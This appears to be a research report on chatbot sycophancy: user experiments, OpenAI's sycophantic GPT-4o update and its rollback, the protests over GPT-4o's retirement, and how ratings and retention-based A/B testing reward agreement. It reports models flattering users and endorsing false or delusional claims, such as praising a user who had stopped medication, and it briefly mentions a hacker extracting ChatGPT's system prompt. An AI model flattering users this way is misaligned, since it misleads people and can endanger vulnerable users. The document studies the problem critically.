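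The more sycophantic version did slightly worse on every measure. On five-point scales, participants rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They asked for it again 1.5 percentage points less often, compared with an average of 65% for all the chatbots. This last difference is significant only at the 10% level, and given its standard error, the data are consistent with anything from no change to a drop of about three points. The results do not prove that people avoid extra sycophancy, but they make it unlikely that people seek it out in decisions of this kind.

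Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2. Participants asked for the newer model again 5.6 points more often, nearly four times the difference that sycophancy made. If users choose this way in the market, a company gains more from a better model than from a more flattering one.

Advice from the ordinary chatbot also drew people's decisions closer together. Without a chatbot, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely choices vary) apart. The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap and made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version had almost none of this moderating effect. It did not push people further apart, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would.

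A likely explanation is that even when 62% of a chatbot's arguments support the user's side, the other 38% support the opposing side, and the user may not have considered those. This may also explain why extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful, since it replaced some of the new information.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested levels of sycophancy above and below the default, using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to be respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. A mildly sycophantic version looked for merit in whatever the user thought, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

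In tests without human participants, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time when a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, compared with 60% for the default, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. On neutral general-knowledge questions, all four were about equally accurate, so the instructions had changed how the model responded to people but not its ability to answer correctly.

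The researchers then assigned 200 people to one of the four versions for discussions of a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stricter moderation of social media. The objective version was the least popular, with average ratings of 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust, and after adjustment both scored slightly lower on satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

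Another 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for those with the default, but their final emails were no better. The objective version therefore had no visible benefit to offset its unpopularity, at least on tasks this easy.

### Whether people notice the sycophancy

Selection for sycophancy is more likely if users mistake it for good advice. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Participants trusted a reply less when a label led them to believe it came from an AI rather than a person, but sycophancy influenced them just as much.

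PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed politics with chatbots. Participants tended to see a sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and a disagreeable one as highly biased.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested whether people could learn the truth from an agreeable chatbot. They asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three had to be even. Everyone started with the example 2-4-6. In each round, participants guessed the rule and a chatbot gave them another set that obeyed the hidden rule. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which seems to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it.

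| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever an unmodified GPT-5.1 chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The unmodified chatbot had almost the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. With both, users became more confident, but very few found the rule. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would grow more confident without getting closer to the truth if she believed the examples were independent evidence. Suppose 70 of 100 people start with one guess and 30 with another, and a chatbot shows each person examples that fit her guess. Each person becomes surer of her guess as the examples keep fitting it, but the split stays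 at 70 to 30 on average because the examples carry no information about which guess is right.

People were not asked which chatbot they preferred, but some dropped out before giving a final confidence rating. The dropout rate was highest, at 16.1%, among those who saw random sets, who also learned the most. It was 1.8% among those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. People who saw random sets may have left because they were frustrated at being wrong, but the random numbers could also have made the game seem confusing or broken.

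People notice some kinds of sycophancy. Sun and Wang (2025) separately varied how much a chatbot agreed with users and how friendly it was. Agreement without flattery increased trust, but agreement from a very friendly chatbot reduced it because the combination seemed insincere. Users may therefore punish gushing praise but still reward quiet agreement, which is harder to spot.

The parts of sycophancy that please people may also differ from the parts that mislead them. PsyPost reports that in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, validation accounted for most of the enjoyment, while one-sided facts accounted for most of the shift toward extreme opinions. If this holds more widely, a company could give users both the warmth they like and a balanced account of the facts, and lose little by it.

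### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they compared, what people talked about and how people expressed a preference. The comparison seems to matter most.

| Experiment | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemned the user's conduct | Close to commercial assistants | Intention to return 13% higher for the more sycophantic version |
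| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Instructed to affirm | 54.6% chose the more sycophantic version |
| Naveed and Fain | Instructed to be objective | Default | Satisfaction about 0.6 points higher for the default |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Instructed to be sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Close to commercial assistants | Instructed to build the user's confidence | Chosen again 1.5 points less often |

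In the first three rows, the less sycophantic version is less sycophantic than ordinary products, and people prefer the alternative. In the last two, it is about as sycophantic as ordinary products, and people gain nothing from more sycophancy. Naveed and Fain found both patterns in one experiment with the same topics and questions, so the choice of comparison alone can produce the apparent conflict between studies.

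The subject of the conversation may matter too. People may mainly want sympathy when they describe a quarrel with a partner, but the right figure when they estimate a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones. But the subject can't explain all the results, because Naveed and Fain's participants discussed political opinions, which have no correct answer, and still did not favour the extra-sycophantic versions.

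The remaining possible explanation for the different results is that some measures capture what people say and others capture what they do. A person who rates a chatbot highly may never use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's measure comes closest to a real choice, although the prize was only a single conversation of a few minutes. Participants' ratings and choices agreed in that study, which suggests that the type of measure doesn't explain why its result differs from the others.

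None of these experiments tracked people moving between assistants in daily life. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* comes closer to natural behaviour because it uses 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from late 2025. Some users reported that Claude or Gemini had criticised work that ChatGPT praised. Others, especially people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought out affirming answers. These posts show that both kinds of user exist, but not how many of either kind changed assistants as a result.

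### Whether users prefer a moderate level

Together, the results suggest that users like some sycophancy, but only up to a point. If existing models are already near the level users like most, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, user choice would keep sycophancy above zero but would not keep raising it.

A simple model shows how this would work. Let *s* be the share of a chatbot's arguments that support the user's leaning, so that 50% is balanced, and let *p* be the share that users like best. Suppose that their approval falls equally on both sides of *p*:

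approval = *A* − *B*(*s* − *p*)²,

where *A* is the highest possible approval and *B* sets how quickly it falls. A company that tests a version with a share of *s* + *d* against its current one will find that the new version wins only if *s* + *d*/2 is below *p*. It will therefore keep raising sycophancy until it is within half a step of the users' favourite level, and then stop. A company that starts above *p* will find that less sycophantic versions win.

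Conlon and Schwardmann's results allow a rough estimate of *p*. Their participants liked a chatbot with 62% supporting arguments slightly better than one with 77%. If approval has the shape described above, *p* must be below the midpoint of the two, or about 70%. They did not test a balanced (50%) chatbot, but if their participants would have liked it less than the ordinary 62% one, as Naveed and Fain's participants did with the objective version, *p* is also above 56%. Both limits assume that approval is symmetric around *p*, and the lower one also assumes that a result from a different task applies here.

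Evidence from existing models is consistent with this. All of the 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but all were less sycophantic than the extra-sycophantic version. About 65% were also less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Companies' first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than their later ones. Since 2024, sycophancy has trended only slightly upward, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.136, where *p* is here the probability of a trend at least this strong if there were really none). Even if that trend is real and continues, models would take about ten years to reach the extra-sycophantic version's level.

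A rise followed by a plateau is consistent with companies moving toward a favourite level and stopping there, but similar training methods or deliberate limits on sycophancy could have produced the same pattern. The comparison covers only each model's first reply to questions about economic and social decisions, so it could miss assistants that give in later in a conversation or have become more flattering about personal matters.

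The interpretation that users prefer moderate sycophancy is weakest for personal advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants may have rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot lower because it gave them less information that was useful. People can notice this when they are trying to solve a problem, but they may not in a personal quarrel. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, the two groups gave similar ratings for practical advice and new perspectives, but the sycophantic version scored much higher on emotional support. If users feel the benefits of validation but not its drawbacks, they could prefer much more sycophancy than today's products offer. None of these experiments compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one on users' own dilemmas, which would settle the question.

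Experiments that vary sycophancy in small steps, instead of comparing two or three versions, could show whether approval of it peaks and then falls or merely levels off. If it levels off, users' choices would not select against excessive sycophancy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a similar experiment on a related trait, how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user. The researchers set the trait at different strengths and fitted a curve to people's preferences over 20 sessions.

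A single favourite level of sycophancy is also an average over people who want different things. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, some people chose the challenging chatbot even though a sycophantic one was available. If companies adapt their assistants to each user, the average level of sycophancy could stay the same while the people most attracted to validation receive much more of it.

A moderate level of flattery may still be harmful. Under pressure, the default model in Naveed and Fain's tests ended up with the wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 18% for the objective version. The sycophantic chatbot that made Cheng and colleagues' participants less willing to apologise was about as approving as the assistants already on the market. If selection keeps assistants at the level of flattery users like best, it will also tend to undo a company's attempts to go below that level.

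## GPT-4o: the flattering update and the customers who wanted the model back

Experiments record how a few hundred people react to a chatbot, while OpenAI could see how millions reacted to changes involving GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for most people from May 2024 to August 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released a more sycophantic version that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because of public ridicule. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, and some customers demanded the old one back.

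### How the April update became sycophantic

The update that reached all users on 25 April combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. They included better use of memory from past conversations, fresher data and an additional training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

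Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while an agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 30% of the total, the candid answer still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69. Now suppose better memory lets the assistant tailor its agreement to the user, raising the agreeable answer's thumbs score to 1.0. The agreeable answer then wins by 0.72 to 0.71, and training makes agreement more likely. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

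The model's instructions may also have contributed to the flattery. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. The prompt apparently instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" during the update, and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" after the rollback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the prompt caused some of the flattery, user ratings explain less of it, but OpenAI has not published how much each contributed.

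### The tests and the decision to release

According to OpenAI, the update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

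Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which gives more detail about what the tests rewarded. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

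OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI has publicly mentioned users' positive reactions but not this daily return rate.

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific concern to weigh against the test results.

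After the release, teams at OpenAI concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The sycophancy therefore seems to have come mainly from ratings, and the A/B test failed to stop it. It is less clear whether the test also favoured HH because it was sycophantic. HH differed from the other versions in other ways, and people may have returned for its memory or its better answers. OpenAI has not published how much return rates differed or how the losing versions performed.

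### Approving updates by retention as a form of training

Choosing updates by retention can have much the same effect as training a model on retention. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each answer earns a reward *r* of either 1 or 0, and training changes the model by

*r* × *g*,

where *g* is the adjustment that makes that answer more likely. A successful answer changes the model and an unsuccessful one leaves it alone. A company that releases an update only if it raises retention follows the same rule, with the update as *g* and the test result as *r*. Over many updates, the assistant accumulates whatever brings people back, even if no engineer ever trains it on retention.

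Some of those traits, such as accuracy, will be useful. Others might include agreeing with users, asking a follow-up question after giving a full answer, or bluffing instead of admitting ignorance so that the user doesn't try a rival.

The comparison is loose in two ways. Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward the answers that scored well, whereas an A/B test can only accept or reject changes that engineers have already made, often for unrelated reasons. An A/B test also provides far less information than reinforcement learning, which scores a vast number of individual answers. A yes-or-no decision on one update gives at most one bit, and choosing the best of five candidates gives about 2.3 bits. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so choosing each from five candidates would have supplied fewer than 12 bits in total.

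Even so, a few choices can add up. Suppose five candidates differ in sycophancy by chance, and the correlation between sycophancy and retention is 0.3. The best of five random draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the best retention will be about 0.3 × 1.16 = 0.35 standard deviations more sycophantic than average. If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner and varies as much as the first, five updates will make the model about 1.7 standard deviations more sycophantic. The correlation may not be positive for every kind of conversation, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra sycophancy slightly less.

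Retention was also only one of the criteria in April, because candidates had to pass other tests first and staff could have overruled the result. The pressure would grow if companies tested more changes and let the results decide more often. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

### Why ridicule stopped an update that users had liked

Complaints began as soon as the update reached everyone. ChatGPT told a user who was mocking it that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Georgetown Law describes a more alarming case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

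In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This explanation is incomplete, because the public turned against the update within two days, well before a long-term measure could have shown anything. Long-term satisfaction also may not favour candour, since a sycophantic chatbot was still the most popular after three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

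The number of users is probably a better explanation. An A/B test reports averages, which can hide a strong reaction from a minority. Suppose one user in 1,000 finds the flattery so absurd that they complain in public. In a test group of 100,000, that is 100 people, who barely affect the average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would produce 500,000 complaints.

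People who saw the examples online could also judge the flattery without being its target. Goldman, who had asked ChatGPT about ideas for an outline, admits that its praise felt good until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate.

The rollback is good evidence that user pressure does not always increase sycophancy. But ridicule led OpenAI to correct only the most conspicuous part of the problem. The company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the last couple of updates made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A trait can therefore survive selection because it comes with something valuable, even if few users want it.

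Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". Ridicule likewise works against obvious sycophancy, such as praise for a soggy cereal café, but not against a one-sided account of a marriage when only one spouse reads it.

There is no published evidence that the update drove users away. It was fully in place for about three days, and OpenAI responded to complaints before many people could have left in protest. The threat to its reputation seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the loss of users to competitors.

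### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The new model was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. Within hours, people were protesting online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

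Those subscribers did not always get the model they selected. In late September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, although developers could still use some versions of it through its programming interface.

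In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is about 900,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, and fewer if it refers to daily users. The figure understates how many people would have liked the model, because free users could not select it and subscribers had to pick it instead of the default. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even so, most people who could have kept using GPT-4o evidently did not.

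Two studies examined why protesters wanted GPT-4o back. One, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with some posts doing both. People praised its warmth and its support without judgement, and several mourned it as a friend.

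Wu's study covers more of the dispute, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the posts clear enough to analyse, 22,879 contained a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
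| Style of interaction and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Practical support and a shared history | 11.4% |

Posts could count toward two categories, so the figures add up to more than 100%. No category isolates sycophancy. Someone who valued emotional support may have missed being told they were right, but may also have missed the model's patience or familiar tone. Many complaints about rights concerned OpenAI's decision to remove the model without asking users. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

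Some complaints were about competence. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction. The user said GPT-4o had pointed out symbolism and irony without being asked, whereas GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story that it clearly had not. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English posts, includes posts from people who had lost a companion and from people who thought the new model reasoned badly.

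Protesters often called the later models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint with a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models and concluded that the later ones had not become less empathetic. If so, the protesters were reacting to something else, possibly less validation. But attachment to a familiar personality could produce the same protests without any flattery. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when the companion's personality changed.

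Few protesters talked about moving to a competitor. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu analysed were mainly about alternatives, and Lai also found few stories of people who had moved. One person felt that their companion, Rui, was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. For someone like this, another company's assistant is no substitute. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving an organisation that has got worse) and voice (complaining to it). GPT-4o's defenders mostly used voice, and as paying customers they had some power.

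OpenAI says that feedback from customers who wanted GPT-4o back shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that customers can now adjust how warm ChatGPT is.

Usage figures seem to have pushed the company in the same direction. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

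This is the case's most direct evidence that competition for users can penalise a less sycophantic model. Unlike the protests, usage figures reflect everyone who uses the product. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in its abilities as well as its tone, and rivals were improving at the same time, so the figures cannot show how much usage it lost by being less sycophantic.

### How many people use several assistants

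*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports a survey of 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but handled a third of coding tasks.

A user can add a second assistant instead of switching. In July 2026 figures from PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini, so at least 20% must have used both. This weakens the pressure on a company because an annoyed user may stay for other tasks, but it also strengthens that pressure because a user with both apps installed can easily move a single conversation to the other.

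Most people who switch assistants started with ChatGPT. In Awan and colleagues' survey, it was the previous main assistant for 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Gemini and 11 of the 14 who had switched to Claude. A fifth of the survey's 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, so dissatisfaction is not the only reason to leave. Gemini also benefits from being built into other Google products. PYMNTS found that 73% of people using AI platforms on Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones.

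When Awan and colleagues asked about the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models, 5 of 170 people (2.9%) mentioned sycophancy, compared with 22.4% who mentioned false or invented information and 15.3% who mentioned refusals or excessive filtering. The few complaints about sycophancy concerned Claude in particular. The respondents were mostly technically minded, and people who do not notice sycophancy cannot complain about it. The survey therefore shows that few people leave an assistant because it flatters them, but it does not show how many stay for that reason.

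Participants in *One Is Not Enough* described how hard it is to leave an assistant that already knows them. Tools for importing chat history could make leaving easier, but none of these surveys measured whether the tools lead more people to leave. Such tools would probably have done little for users who wanted GPT-4o back, because an imported history carries over facts about the user but not the old model's manner.

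### What market shares can say about sycophancy

ChatGPT lost ground to its rivals during 2026. The American Bazaar reports that its share, as measured by Sensor Tower, fell from 50% in January to less than that by the end of May. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, the proportion of American consumers who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July, while Gemini's rose by 6.8. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that Gemini and Claude were still catching up in October. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) measures use more broadly, counting anyone who ever uses a chatbot.

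| What the figure counts | Date (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it | February | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |
| Sensor Tower's market share | End of May | 46% | 27.7% | 10.3% | The American Bazaar |
| Main assistant of US users | June | 58% | 25% | 7% | *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* |
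| Preferred AI tool of US consumers | July | 33.7% | 18.2% | – | EMARKETER |
| Web and app sessions | September | Over 81% | – | – | EconoTimes |
| Web traffic | October | 56.4% | – | – | Qué! |

An assistant's share can fall even if none of its users leave, because newcomers may choose a rival. Hale (2026) points out in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users when its share dropped below half. EconoTimes reports that total sessions across six chatbots rose by 37% in the year to September 2026.

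Claude's growth shows how hard it is to infer users' reasons from such data. In surveys between March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise in weekly use. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six-month retention among new users of Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%. People may have stayed because Claude was good at coding or because OpenAI had annoyed them. These figures don't show whether users found Claude more candid or more agreeable.

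The GPT-4o episodes are also too small to explain the movement in market shares. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days. It finally retired GPT-4o during the period when Sensor Tower recorded a four-point drop in ChatGPT's share. But if the 0.1% of users who still chose the model had all moved to competitors, a share of 50% would have fallen by only 0.05 points. Even if ten times as many had left in sympathy, the loss would have been half a point.

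Data from OpenAI's A/B tests would be much more informative, especially from a test in which the versions differed only in sycophancy.

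## What user ratings reward in chatbots

OpenAI keeps its A/B tests private, but outsiders can study many of the ratings that companies train on or compete for. These ratings mostly reward answers that are correct, thorough and well laid out. Answers that agree with the user also get higher ratings, usually by a small margin that depends on who is rating and whether the user is right.

### Early evidence from training data

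Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected for training. Crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. The team had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and closeness to the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from those features. The statistical model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

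Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

To test cases where truth and agreement conflict, the team assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. One sycophantic answer supported that belief by claiming that NASA's cameras have filters that make the sun look white. The preference model behind Claude 2 rated sycophantic answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") didn't explain the mistake, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. When the correction did explain the mistake, the model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it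 still rated the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction to the falsehood, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their errors show that a well-written falsehood can fool people, but are not evidence that people enjoy hearing they are right. The falsehoods were also unusually persuasive, since each was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

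Two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning on these preferences. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so ratings were probably not the only cause.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

Raters who prefer agreeable answers may simply be rewarding the assistant for agreeing with users who are right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They had a language model judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them, in 41,783 interactions from three datasets. The datasets were HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used; data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions;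 and Community Alignment, which recorded the choices of people in five countries to capture diverse values.

The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
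| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are small, and in many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with claims that deserved it. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. That result may be imprecise, because the paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, chance alone could move the margin by about 13 points in either direction.

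This may be because Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that ratings favour agreement more when the rater also asked the question, because the rater then shares the mistaken belief. If so, thumbs-up ratings from users would be a worse training signal than independent raters' judgements. The Arena result for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, but Arena's overall margin is slightly lower than that of HH-RLHF, whose crowd workers only judged as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them, so this comparison can't show whether the conjecture is correct.

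### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues calculate how far training can magnify a slight preference among raters. They analyse a standard form of training, which increases a model's score while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(β × score)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here β measures how hard the company trains. Sycophancy increases if agreeable answers are over-represented among those with high scores.

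Suppose a model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to an otherwise equal correction 55 times in 100. A standard preference model converts this into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Light training (β = 1) raises the rate of agreement only to 23%, but stronger training raises it to 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7% even at β = 10, so training produces much less false agreement when the model starts out confident in the correct answer.

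Training can also reduce agreement even when agreement wins most comparisons, because strong preferences affect the scores more than mild ones. Suppose agreement wins 60% of comparisons against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% against the tenth, which is much better. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but corrections have the higher average score, so light training makes the model less sycophantic.

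Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available preference models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The preference models gave the endorsements a higher average score on 30% to 40% of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training a model on these scores could therefore make it more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on the rest.

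Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove this pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The team then trained one of Meta's small Llama models on each of 20 qualities, once with criteria favouring the quality and once with criteria favouring its opposite. The favourable criteria produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, with an average of 39.9% of test answers compared with 36.9% for the opposite criteria. But the team had chosen these qualities because they were likely to have this effect, and 20 qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

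A model can also become more sycophantic after training, when it is given information about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. Storing information about users in a chatbot's memory can also make them reluctant to leave, so a company that adds memory to keep them may increase sycophancy even if nobody has rated an agreeable answer highly.

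### Reactions from people using Meta AI and Claude

Meta has tested training a chatbot directly on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which Meta AI replies would receive a heart emoji from users, then trained a chatbot on those predictions alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the predictions a small weight in training increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%.

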